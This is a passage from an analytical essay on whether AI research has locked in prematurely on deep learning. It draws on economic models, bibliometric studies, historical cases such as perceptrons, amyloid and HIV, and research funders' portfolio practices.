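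Economists have found further reasons why competition may not produce the right mix. In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), Daron Acemoglu argued that inventors neglect technologies that will be useful only later, because others will have improved on their inventions by then. In *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (2012), Kortum gave the example of electric cars, which had no mass market yet, so an innovation in them could not earn much.

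Suppose demand for an alternative takes ten years to arrive on average, and someone improves on the best version every five years on average. If the chance of each event stays constant over time, an inventor has only a one-in-three chance of still owning the best version when demand arrives. Society benefits even if the inventor loses out, because later versions build on the first. The argument depends on the alternative eventually being useful and on later inventors not paying earlier ones. Acemoglu thought that researchers with varied interests could partly correct the problem, since some would work on alternatives for reasons other than profit.

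Competition can also draw researchers to the same projects. Suppose two laboratories each choose between an easy project worth 10 that is certain to succeed and a hard one worth 20 that has a one-in-five chance of success. If both choose the easy project, each has an even chance of finishing first and can expect 5. Neither will switch, because the hard project has an expected value of only 4. Together they produce 10, but they would produce 14 on average if each took a different project.

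Hopenhayn and Squintani describe the general form of this problem in *On the Direction of Innovation*. Too many researchers enter popular areas because each newcomer ignores the loss to everyone already working there. A popular area may not be the most valuable one, and may just offer many incremental improvements. Their result assumes that researchers can move freely between areas, which is a strong assumption when an approach takes years to learn.

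However, market competition can make research too adventurous as well as too cautious. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found that firms race towards easy but less valuable projects, but also pursue difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value. Giant language models might be an example of the latter, since few rivals can afford to copy them.

Bryan and Lemus also found that a policy can correct the direction of research only if it accounts for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes reward inventions that exist. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, which Marginal Revolution (2017) reproduced, such policies may even leave society worse off than no policy. Showing that AI has converged prematurely poses the same difficulty, because the most important evidence concerns systems that nobody has built. The economic models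 give reasons to suspect that researchers neglect alternatives, but they don't provide an estimate of how much.

### Signs that a field is locked in

Without estimates of p and k, we have to rely on indirect signs that researchers stay with an approach because leaving is hard. One sign is hardware that suits only the dominant approach. In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker used that term for cases where an idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

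*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) gives a plausible example of premature convergence. Artificial neurons in a spiking neural network, like neurons in the brain, respond only when their inputs change, which saves energy. Researchers have proposed such networks since the 1990s, but they never became popular, largely because they are hard to run on standard hardware.

Fishman and Hancox-Li also describe a brain-inspired change whose neglect hardware cannot explain. Ordinary artificial neurons add up their inputs and then transform the total, whereas biological neurons also transform the inputs before adding them. Researchers could often imitate this by changing a single line of code, yet few do. Fishman and Hancox-Li think this is because researchers care more about performance than about resemblance to the brain. The neglect of an alternative this easy to try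 is weak evidence of lock-in.

Unequal engineering effort is another sign that convergence may be premature. Transformers overtook older convolutional networks at recognising images, but Fishman and Hancox-Li report that convolutional networks became competitive again on large image collections after researchers gave them some of the same design improvements. In metric learning, which trains systems to judge how similar two things are, most of a decade's apparent progress disappeared once researchers accounted for the growth in computing power. If an approach loses much of its lead when its rivals receive equal tuning, the field prefers it partly because of past investment.

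Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, can also entrench an approach. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argue that the spread of benchmarks prepared the way for deep learning by making predictive accuracy the main standard of success. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces the practice to DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the late 1980s, after years of disappointed hopes for AI, DARPA began to set narrow tasks with public training data and to score systems on data they had not seen. This helped move the field from symbolic methods to machine learning.

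A public benchmark can also help an unpopular approach, because anyone can enter and a good score is hard to ignore. Deep learning benefited this way when it succeeded on ImageNet in 2012. Benchmarks therefore encourage convergence on whatever scores best. That convergence is justified if the scores reflect what people want from AI.

Scores support only limited conclusions, though. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that a score can estimate how well a system would do on new examples from the same source if the test data are independent of the system and representative of that source. A claim about image recognition in general needs further evidence. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between approaches once the best systems have nearly perfect scores. On MNIST, a test of recognising handwritten digits, current methods are right about 99.87 per cent of the time, so a better approach could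 score only slightly higher.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies and concluded that benchmarks also affect how developers train and use their models. Developers spend heavily on good scores. The paper cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and few advocates of a minority approach could match that. Benchmarks would be strong evidence of lock-in if approaches ranked differently on tests with little data or a fixed energy budget, and researchers continued to ignore those tests even though users cared about them.

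Reviewers' tastes can have a similar effect. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, argues that reviewers often treat scale and complexity as signs of depth, and that demands for large experiments make it costly for small groups to test simple ideas. A new approach usually starts with small experiments, so these habits would hurt it more than an established one. But the paper does not measure reviewers' decisions. Comparing acceptance rates for similar small studies of deep learning and of its rivals would be better evidence.

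Skills may be the hardest thing to restore. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that researchers have refined their intuitions about neural networks over many years, and that anyone trying to build a competitive image classifier with other methods would lack both that experience and the software. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, also notes that moving scientists from one method to another is hard in practice, and stresses training and recruitment. One could check whether universities still teach an approach, whether its software still runs, and how long a new doctoral student would need to reproduce its best results.

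Returning to an alternative can also become easier. In *Thoughts On the State of NLP*, Hovy (2026) observes that ideas are becoming easier to implement as language models take over coding. If so, deep learning may be making it easier to develop alternatives to deep learning. The benefit is probably smaller for unusual methods, because language models are trained on less code for them.

Together, such signs could show that a field is locked in, but not that it locked in prematurely, because a field that has made the right choice also accumulates specialised chips, software and skills.

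### Is AI's convergence justified?

Fishman and Hancox-Li doubt that AI researchers have good scientific reasons to unify their field around transformers. Physicists can expect a unified theory to succeed because all matter consists of the same few kinds of particle. A comparable reason in AI would be that successful networks share the brain's basic structure, but transformers were not inspired by biology. A single model that handles many tasks might also contain separate mechanisms for each, in which case its success would not be evidence of a common explanation.

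They accept that shared tools help researchers read work from other areas and reuse its techniques. But they argue that scientists who use machine learning can place more trust in a result if several different methods lead to it. A combination of diverse methods can also be more accurate than a combination of similar methods that are each strong individually. Their main concern is that each decision to improve the dominant approach makes the next such decision easier. They conclude that the only way to know whether an alternative would be more effective is to put a similar amount of time and energy into it.

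François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, said in a 2024 interview that language models had drawn attention away from other ideas, and that OpenAI had set back progress towards human-level AI by perhaps five to ten years. This is hard to test because we can't observe what would have happened if researchers had spread their effort more widely. However, the faster language models improve, the faster the neglected alternatives would have had to improve for the claim to be true.

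Language models have improved very fast, and some of the clearest evidence is in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies limits on how well efficient algorithms can approximate the answers to many optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. In the same month, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central theory in particle physics, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. These proofs show that deep learning can produce original mathematics.

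These results support both the heavy investment in deep learning and the case for continuing to develop other approaches that can be combined with it. The formal version of the Unique Games proof is written for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against explicit logical rules. Lean belongs to the tradition of symbolic reasoning, and it is valuable here because people kept developing such tools while most AI researchers worked on something else.

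Hovy, who studies language processing, argues that the problem in his field is that researchers mistake better benchmark scores for scientific or social progress, not that everyone uses transformers. In his view, using transformers need not harm good ideas, and researchers should pay more attention to which questions are worth asking and to the people who use their systems. If he is right, the diversity of questions and standards matters more than the diversity of approaches. Even so, varied questions offer little protection if every system used to answer them has the same defect.

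### What continued success shows

Deep learning's record is good evidence that its potential is high, and in Kitcher's model a higher potential justifies a larger share of researchers. The record is weaker evidence that nearly all researchers should still work on deep learning, because a fast-growing field can make impressive progress even when each additional researcher adds little. If the most recent increase in researchers or spending produced a lot of progress, AI is more like the example in which k is 0.01, and concentration is sensible. If it produced little, some of the newest researchers would probably achieve more working on other approaches.

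Deep learning's success can also make an alternative less valuable without showing how well that alternative could work. Once language models can solve a problem cheaply and reliably, nobody needs another approach to solve it. Alternatives are then worth pursuing for what deep learning still does badly, such as learning from little data or guaranteeing safe behaviour. Its results in mathematics are little evidence about these weaknesses, because a proof checker can reject a faulty proof before it does any harm, while a mistaken medical diagnosis may have no such check.

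A paradigm's success doesn't show how well an untried alternative would have done with the same money, hardware and talent. In Arthur's model, the winning technology keeps improving whether or not its rival would have become better. Poor results at a small scale don't show that an alternative would also do poorly at a larger one, because neural networks looked unpromising too before researchers had enough data and computing power.

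On this evidence, it is reasonable for most AI researchers to work on deep learning, but not to let every serious alternative shrink until it has too few researchers to test it properly. In a field this large, a few hundred people could work on each of several alternatives without slowing deep learning much. A claim of premature lock-in would become much stronger if such groups received good hardware and several years of support, made rapid progress, and still could not attract other researchers.

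## Testing the measures on past cases

A diversity index predicts premature lock-in if it falls before fields settle too early and falls less often in fields that settle well. The evidence on this is mostly individual histories and a few large citation studies. The best-documented history is the rivalry between neural networks and symbolic AI, in which the leading approach lost its position and later regained it.

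### Neural networks against symbolic AI

In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) used citations to track neural networks and symbolic AI over time. In February 2018 they searched the Web of Science for terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning", which gave 106,278 papers on neural networks, and for terms such as "expert system" and "theorem prover", which gave 65,522 on symbolic AI. For each set of papers, they then counted the cited publications from each period. Neural networks led at first, symbolic AI led from about the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks have led since.

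If one approach has 80 per cent of the work and the other has 20, the effective number of approaches (of order 2) is about 1.5, whichever leads. An index based on these two categories would therefore have fallen as symbolic AI took over, risen towards 2 as neural networks caught up, and fallen again as they pulled ahead. The first fall, about twenty years before the neural-network revival, looks like a correct warning.

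Nobody could have drawn this graph in the 1960s. A perceptron paper from 1962 counts if later researchers cited it, so the revival of neural networks raises the early figures. The search terms also come from people who knew which approaches would matter. A fair test would use only the records and categories available at the time.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes what those records might have shown. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, which learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. Researchers could train perceptrons with one layer of adjustable connections but had no good method for training several layers. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what single-layer machines could not do, and many people took it as a verdict on neural networks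 in general.

By then, two of the three main groups had already left. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved to signal processing for antennas and telephones, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had switched to robotics after its funding ran out in 1966. Only Rosenblatt's group was still working on perceptrons. A count of publications would probably have shown these departures late, since papers report work funded earlier.

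Funding data might have given an earlier sign. The US Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main supporter, typically gave grants of $40,000 to $50,000. The defence research agency ARPA, which favoured symbolic AI, could spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on a project. Olazaran cites a report that ARPA provided about 75 per cent of American AI funding from 1964 to 1974. With a share that large, the effective number of funders at order 2 cannot exceed 1.8.

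Neural networks survived the 1970s mostly outside AI. Researchers such as Teuvo Kohonen and Stephen Grossberg developed them as models of the brain and memory, and this work was relatively strong in Europe. An index of AI papers alone would have shown the approach close to extinction, but adding neuroscience and psychology papers would have revealed a small, active minority.

The counts did not anticipate the revival either. In 1986 a group of researchers popularised back-propagation, a method for training networks with several layers. According to Olazaran, Rappa and Debackere (1989), in *The emergence of a new technology*, estimated that the number of neural-network researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. McCain (2005) found that the number of neural-network clusters in a map of citations grew eightfold from 1989 to 1990. Attendance at meetings reacted faster than citations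 did:

| Year | Sign of revival |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 60 people attend a neural-network meeting in Santa Barbara |
| 1986 | 160 attend a second meeting, in Utah |
| 1987 | 1,500 attend the first large international conference |
| 1988 | 2,200 attend the second |
| 1989–1990 | Neural-network clusters in the citation map multiply by eight |

Most of the newcomers came from outside symbolic AI. Olazaran also reports a 1990 survey of 700 neural-network researchers, in which 34 per cent came from electrical engineering, 19 per cent from physical science and only 18 per cent from computer science. A field's ability to change course may thus depend on people an index of that field does not include.

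The convergence of the 1960s seems to have been premature in the sense used here. Minsky and Papert's proofs covered single-layer machines, and they called their pessimism about more complex ones an intuitive judgement. It is less clear that the convergence did much harm. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

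Later accounts are also an unreliable guide to whether a convergence was justified. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argued that the standard story, in which Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks were a dead end, was a product of symbolic AI's rise. People rewrote that story after neural networks returned. Someone scoring the episode from textbooks in 1975 would have called the convergence justified.

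### The deep-learning revolution

A comparison of neural networks with symbolic AI gives no warning of the next upheaval, in 2012, because it leaves out statistical methods, the approach that lost. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) describes how deep learning displaced those methods at the leading machine-learning conferences. Before that, mainstream researchers widely regarded deep networks as impractical and inelegant, but neural networks were already ahead of symbolic AI in the citation history, so a two-category index would have suggested that they had won. The keyword index of Lu and colleagues, which covers all of computer science, gave no warning either, because it showed no narrowing until 2017.

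Bao and colleagues identified 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at those two conferences until 2022. For each year, they used a language model to score how similar a researcher's new papers were to that person's earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, and called this score persistence. They compared each researcher's more and less persistent years, adjusting for coauthors and the previous year's results.

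From 2013, an extra 10 points of persistence was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year but a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. The citation penalty was close to zero until 2015 and reached 2.8 points by 2022. Researchers therefore had little citation incentive to switch during the first three years of the revolution, and an analyst tracking citations would have seen little sign of it.

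Persistence is linked more firmly to output than to citations. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the more persistent ones published 0.84 more papers a year, but the gap in citation rank shrank to about one point and could have been due to chance. Researchers seem to publish less because they change direction, and anyone claiming lock-in needs to show this kind of penalty for switching. If so, counting papers may also exaggerate how many people still work on older methods, and so delay any sign of narrowing.

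However, a high persistence score doesn't necessarily mean that a researcher stayed with a losing approach, since someone who had worked on neural networks since the 1990s and carried on would also score high. Researchers whose early work was closer to deep learning tended to be slightly more persistent, presumably because they had less need to change approach.

Many researchers also disappeared from the data. The number who published at the two conferences each year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Those who left had published less and received fewer citations than those who stayed, but had not been noticeably more or less persistent. Some may have continued with older methods elsewhere, as the neural-network researchers of the 1970s did.

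### Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's research is a common example of alleged lock-in outside AI. The amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, holds that the disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain. Companies spent the next three decades testing drugs against amyloid, and nearly all of the drugs failed.

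How dominant the amyloid hypothesis was depends on what one counts. *History and Progress of Hypotheses and Clinical Trials for Alzheimer's Disease* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) sorts clinical trials by the hypothesis behind them. Amyloid accounted for about 22 per cent of trials, theories about neurotransmitters for 19, theories about mitochondria (the cell's power supply) for 17 and theories about tau, another protein, for 13. Those shares give an effective number of hypotheses at order 2 of between 6 and 8, which would not have raised concern about lock-in.

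Funding gives a different impression. Charles Piller reported in *Science* in 2022 that the US National Institutes of Health was spending about $1.6 billion a year on projects that mentioned amyloid, roughly half of its Alzheimer's budget. If half the money went to one hypothesis, the effective number could not exceed 4. But a project can mention amyloid while testing something else, and a count of trials gives a small vitamin trial the same weight as one with 1,800 patients. Both figures are also snapshots, so they don't show whether the field had narrowed.

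The critics' main evidence was testimony. In a 2019 investigation for the health news site STAT, Sharon Begley reported that researchers with other theories of Alzheimer's disease had struggled to publish, win grants and find jobs, and that they blamed influential supporters of the amyloid hypothesis. Such obstacles would be signs of lock-in. However, scientists whose ideas fail for good reasons may make the same complaints, and interviews alone are not enough to tell the two groups apart.

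Then two antibodies that remove amyloid produced clear results. Van Dyck and colleagues (*Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, 2023) gave 1,795 people either lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. Patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale of impairment, 27 per cent less than the 1.66 points for those on the placebo. Sims and colleagues (*Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease*, 2023) found a difference of 29 per cent among 1,736 people. Both drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice a benefit of this size.

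These results make it hard to call amyloid a dead end, but they do not show that the field explored its alternatives properly. There is some evidence against a strict lock-in, because an idea not centred on amyloid could still attract a very large investment. Novo Nordisk tested semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug, on more than 3,800 people with early Alzheimer's, and announced in November 2025 that the drug had failed to slow the disease.

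The case has no settled answer against which to test diversity measures. A judge in early 2022 would probably have called the convergence premature, but might have hesitated two years later.

### AIDS research and a convergence that paid off

AIDS research rightly converged much faster. When doctors first described the disease in 1981, the suspected causes included recreational drugs, repeated infections that overloaded the immune system, and known viruses such as cytomegalovirus. A French team isolated the virus now called HIV in 1983, and within about two years most researchers accepted it as the cause. An index of diversity across suspected causes would have dropped almost to its minimum while the alternatives were still largely unexplored.

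This convergence also had a critic who complained of exclusion, the virologist Peter Duesberg, who argued from 1987 that HIV was harmless. For some years, those who held that HIV caused AIDS could point to only limited success with drugs. The first, AZT, reached patients in 1987, but results from the large Concorde trial showed in 1994 that people without symptoms gained no lasting benefit from starting it early. An observer in 1994 could have made much the same case against the HIV hypothesis as critics later made against the amyloid hypothesis.

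Drug combinations changed this from 1996, and the US death rate from HIV fell by 47 per cent the following year. South Africa's government questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and so delayed treatment. Chigwedere and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths. Funding a few dissenting laboratories would not have caused this failure of health policy.

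Strong evidence justified the early convergence, such as AIDS in people whose only known risk was a transfusion from an infected donor. A diversity index doesn't measure the strength of evidence, and its value also depends on how research is categorized. Once researchers agreed on the cause, they developed drugs against several stages of the virus's life cycle, so an index of drug targets would have risen while the index of causes stayed low.

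### Large studies of concentration and progress

Studies that cover many fields avoid the problem of picking famous cases. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As fields grew, citations became more concentrated on papers that were already highly cited. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers faced with too many new papers rely on well-known ones.

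Chu and Evans provide good evidence that growth and concentration go together, but weaker evidence that concentration slows discovery. They judged progress by turnover among highly cited papers, so their measures of concentration and progress both come from citations. A field could keep citing the same classics while its methods improved. Machine learning also fits their theory poorly, since deep learning displaced the established methods while the field was growing quickly.

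Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, used a measure of whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it:

CD = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If a is 6, b is 4 and c is 10, the score is 0.1. A score of 1 means that every later paper counted cites the paper but none of its references. Among 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. Park and colleagues linked the decline to scientists' use of a narrower range of earlier work, which is why people cite their study in debates about research diversity.

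Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, objected that some papers have no references in the database, often because the records are incomplete. For these papers b and c are zero, so any that have been cited score 1. Suppose such papers are 10 per cent of the total in 1945 and 1 per cent in 2010, and all other papers average 0 in both years. The overall average then falls from 0.10 to 0.01, a 90 per cent drop, even though science has not changed.

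Holst and colleagues found that the decline in disruptiveness largely vanished when they removed papers without references. Park and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a significant decline remains after removing them, and that Holst's data contained nearly three times as many such papers as their own. The dispute leaves the size of the decline very uncertain. Even a large decline would do little to reveal lock-in, because it appears in every broad field and so does not distinguish fields that settled on a paradigm too early from those that settled well.

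Lu and colleagues argue that concentration in AI is using up the ideas needed for later breakthroughs, but they concede that neither bibliometric signals nor peer review reliably identifies the research that will start the next cycle. They see this as a reason to protect many lines of work at once. That is reasonable given the uncertainty, but a funder still cannot use their measurements to choose which neglected approach to support or to predict how long it will take to produce results.

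### What a proper test would need

Neural networks, amyloid and HIV are well known because of how they turned out or how fiercely people argued about them, so they can't be used to estimate a measure's error rate. A proper test would start with a list of fields chosen without regard to their later history. The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare premature lock-in is. Suppose 10 fields out of 100 settle too early, and an index falls sharply in 8 of them and in 30 of the other 90. The index catches most of the real cases, but 30 of its 38 alarms are false.

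The test would also have to be fairly large. If upheavals later occurred in 40 per cent of the fields that had narrowed and 20 per cent of those that had not, researchers would need about 80 fields of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers testing a measure on past cases would have to fix the rule for an alarm before looking at the outcomes. For example, the rule might be that the effective number of approaches at order 2 falls by a third within five years. Without a fixed rule, someone can always find a measure, a period and a set of categories for which diversity fell before a known upheaval. The categories should come from reviews and textbooks of the time, and the people who sort the papers should not know which approach later won.

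Outcomes need dates and definitions too. An alarm could count as correct if an approach with under 10 per cent of the work at the time has more than half of it twenty years later. By that standard, a fall in the index in 1966 would not count, because the revival began in 1986 and took years to overtake symbolic AI. It would count if the period were longer, but a warning that may take forty years to come true is of limited use to a funder. The definition also doesn't cover whether the new approach is better, so judges would have to assess that separately, using tests that do not favour either side.

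Cases in which lock-in never ends are the hardest to score. If a field permanently neglects a better approach, no upheaval occurs, and the test counts a correct warning as a false alarm. The dominance of light-water reactors may be such a case. Researchers could get some evidence from events that weaken a dominant group's influence for reasons unrelated to the merits of its ideas. Azoulay and colleagues (2019), cited by Bao and colleagues, found that outsiders move into a field after one of its star scientists dies. If outsiders' contributions after such deaths were more valuable in fields where diversity had previously fallen, that would be much better evidence that the index detects suppressed alternatives.

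## What research funders have done with diversity measures

Research funders often analyse how they spread their grants across topics, and some use the results to set priorities. There is no clear example of a funder that divides its budget according to a diversity index, but few explain their decisions in enough detail to rule it out.

### Describing where the money goes

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes its spending on several hundred diseases and research areas. One project can count towards several of them, so the amounts add up to more than the total budget. A reader can look up how much NIH spends on diabetes, but can't calculate an effective number of areas directly from these figures, because the formula requires shares that add up to 1.

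The US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association, a charity, developed a common classification for Alzheimer's research, known as CADRO, in 2010 so that public and private funders could compare their portfolios. CADRO has separate headings for amyloid and tau, so it comes closer to sorting grants by hypothesis than a search for every project that mentions amyloid does. The Research Council of Norway also publishes analyses of its own portfolios.

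In Denmark, the government's research policy council commissioned Madsen and Aagaard's *Fordeling af forskningsbevillinger i Danmark* (2020), a report on how competitive grants are distributed across disciplines. Their related article, *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, analysed 19,399 grants that 15 public and private funders awarded between 2004 and 2016. The best-funded fifth of grantees received about 75 per cent of the money, and seven of 39 research areas received about 70 per cent. Given the share held by those seven areas, the effective number of areas at order 2 cannot exceed 14.

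Having many funders added less diversity than one might expect. Across 134 diseases, public and private funders' priorities had a correlation of 0.89, and both groups gave most to diabetes and breast cancer. In the doctoral thesis *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, Madsen (2021) argues that funders with similar priorities and criteria can produce more concentration than any of them intended. A funder that looked only at its own grants would not notice this.

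Madsen and Aagaard also compared funding with the years of healthy life that Danes lose to each disease. Back and neck pain accounted for 9 per cent of the years lost but under 1 per cent of the funding. Diabetes received about ten times as much as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which does similar harm. Such gaps may be justified, because extra money may achieve little if nobody has a promising idea for a treatment, and a small country can specialise if other countries fund the research it leaves out.

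Madsen found that a quarter of 858 topics received 70 per cent of the money that seven UK research councils awarded between 2005 and 2017. Uneven funding is not evidence of lock-in, but Madsen also found that topics kept similar funding ranks over time. Those that began in the best-funded quarter still had a median rank around the 73rd percentile in later years, while those that began in the bottom quarter stayed around the 15th. This could mean that early funding attracts more funding, or that some topics remain more important than others.

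One of Madsen's results counts against permanent lock-in. Topics that had received more money in any of the previous four years tended to receive more in a given year, but funding from five years earlier made little difference. Madsen suggests that topics go through shorter cycles of popularity. However, the topics came from clusters of papers that cite one another, so an approach could remain dominant while the topics it was used for changed.

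### Comparing research with needs

A funder may care more about whether a country's research addresses its problems than about how evenly that research is spread. Ciarli and Ràfols (2018), in *The Relation between Research Priorities and Societal Demands*, studied this question for rice, using 105,356 documents from 1983 to 2012. Librarians had tagged each document with terms from a fixed list. Ciarli and Ràfols grouped terms that often occurred together into six topics: plant protection, plant nutrition and yields, traditional genetics, genomics, human consumption, and production practices.

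They then measured how far each country specialised in each topic:

specialisation = topic's share of the country's rice papers ÷ topic's share of all rice papers

Ciarli and Ràfols compared each country's focus on different rice research topics with signs of what the country might need, such as low yields or a population that gets many of its calories from rice. They measured focus with a ratio. If genomics accounts for 30 per cent of a country's rice papers and 20 per cent of all rice papers, the country scores 1.5 for genomics. The main comparison covered 16 countries over 28 years.

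Some research matched apparent needs. Countries with low yields specialised in plant nutrition, traditional genetics and production practices. But countries whose people relied heavily on rice for calories did relatively less research on human consumption, and those that used the most pesticide did less on plant protection. Genomics, which had become the largest topic, was the least related to needs. However, in a separate analysis with less data, countries with more undernourished people did specialise in genomics.

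These are correlations, and some of the indicators are debatable. Heavy pesticide use, for example, might mean farmers already have a solution they are happy with. The data also leave out most company research, and a country can use results from abroad without doing the research itself. Still, the study indicates how well research fits a country's needs, which a diversity index would miss. Suppose one country devotes 40 per cent of its papers to human consumption and 12 per cent to each of the other topics, while another devotes 40 per cent to genomics and 12 per cent to each of the others. Their diversity scores are identical, but if both have malnourished populations, the first country's research probably suits its needs better.

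The National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation (NSF), considers similar publication-based measures of cross-disciplinary research unsuitable for comparing countries. One reason, given in its report *Measuring Cross-Disciplinarity Using Publication Output* (2021), is that citation habits differ between fields. For example, health economists cite fewer papers than biomedical researchers do, so an analyst could mistake a difference in citation habits for a difference in how far research crosses disciplines.

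The board's warning concerns research that combines disciplines, so a funder could still track how it divides its grants among approaches. But the warning suggests that ranking countries by the diversity of their AI research would be unreliable, at least if the ranking relied on citations.

### Deciding which areas should grow

In 2011 the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) divided its portfolio into 113 subjects and announced whether each would grow, stay the same or shrink. According to David Delpy, its chief executive at the time, a government spending review had made it impossible to maintain funding everywhere. EPSRC compared the subjects by capability, quality and importance to the UK, and Delpy did not list diversity among the criteria.

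Jump (2015), in *EPSRC funding shifts power up energy research*, reported how the subjects had fared by April 2014. Jump's figures give this comparison of plans and outcomes:

| EPSRC's plan | Subjects that grew | Subjects that shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Grow | 14 | 3 |
| Maintain | 44 | 38 |
| Reduce | 1 | 13 |

Of the 31 subjects that EPSRC planned to change, 27 moved in the intended direction. This suggests that a funder can alter the balance of its portfolio, although some of the plans may have followed existing trends. Several large changes were unplanned. Research on the built environment, which EPSRC meant to maintain, lost 1.32 percentage points of the budget. The largest loss among subjects marked for reduction was 0.79 points, in synthetic organic chemistry.

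EPSRC repeated the exercise in 2017, after an 18-month consultation with hundreds of senior researchers. According to Chemistry World, it marked 12 of 111 research areas to grow, nine to shrink and 90 to stay the same. Tom Rodden, EPSRC's deputy chief executive, said the plans were unlikely to affect individual proposals, which reviewers would judge first on quality.

EPSRC, now part of the public body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), has since replaced these occasional reviews with continuous monitoring. UKRI's *Managing our portfolio and priorities* describes how staff now combine data on grants and applications with outside reports and the views of advisory teams. The description mentions no diversity index.

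Since 2019, EPSRC has updated its strategies for 23 areas and closed three, including complexity science. It still funds complexity science, but within the areas where researchers apply it. A diversity index based on EPSRC's own categories would count the closure as a loss of variety even though the research continues.

### From a diversity index to advice on AI

Klinger and colleagues at the British innovation foundation Nesta measured the diversity of AI research, and their results reached governments through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* presents these results and recommends that funders give special attention to projects outside deep learning, be patient with them and tolerate failure. It also recommends giving universities more public funding, computing power and data, and creating benchmarks that reward qualities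 such as low energy use.

The essay draws on the 2020 version of the study and describes a decline in diversity starting in the mid-2010s. In the version published in 2022, Klinger and colleagues were more cautious about whether diversity had declined at all. The difference may not matter much for the essay's advice to support alternatives, which rests mainly on a general argument that it is risky to put nearly all of a field's effort into one family of methods. That argument does not depend on how much diversity declined. The essay acknowledges that the study reveals little about the effects of lower diversity and that concentration might even make research more efficient.

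### How funders choose what to support in AI

EPSRC staff have noticed the shift towards deep learning without using a diversity index. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence technologies*, which sets out EPSRC's strategy for the area, notes recent growth in "data intensive sub-symbolic" AI, a category that includes neural networks. The strategy encourages hardware researchers to keep up with these advances, which could make the dominant approach harder to leave if they design chips mainly for neural networks. But it also advises academics not to imitate industry and to work on opportunities that companies have missed or cannot yet profit from.

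UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI between 2026 and 2030. Its strategy emphasises explainable AI, systems that keep people involved in decisions, AI agents, AI that runs on local devices, and AI with a smaller environmental impact. It presents these as areas of British strength or potential. Researchers could pursue all of them with neural networks, so the programme could diversify the topics of AI research without diversifying its approaches.

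Some of the money is for unusually risky work. In August 2026, UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) invited speculative proposals on explainable AI. It offered £12.05 million in total and up to £602,500 per project, enough for 20 projects at the maximum. Under the guidance, applicants need not produce a new model within two years or achieve all their goals. A similar call, *Transformative sustainable AI technologies*, seeks disruptive ideas for reducing AI's environmental impact.

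These calls are open to alternatives to deep learning, but also to new ways of explaining or improving neural networks. The money for explainable AI is less than 1 per cent of UKRI's £1.6 billion. The calls resemble the OECD's advice, but the advice may not have inspired them.

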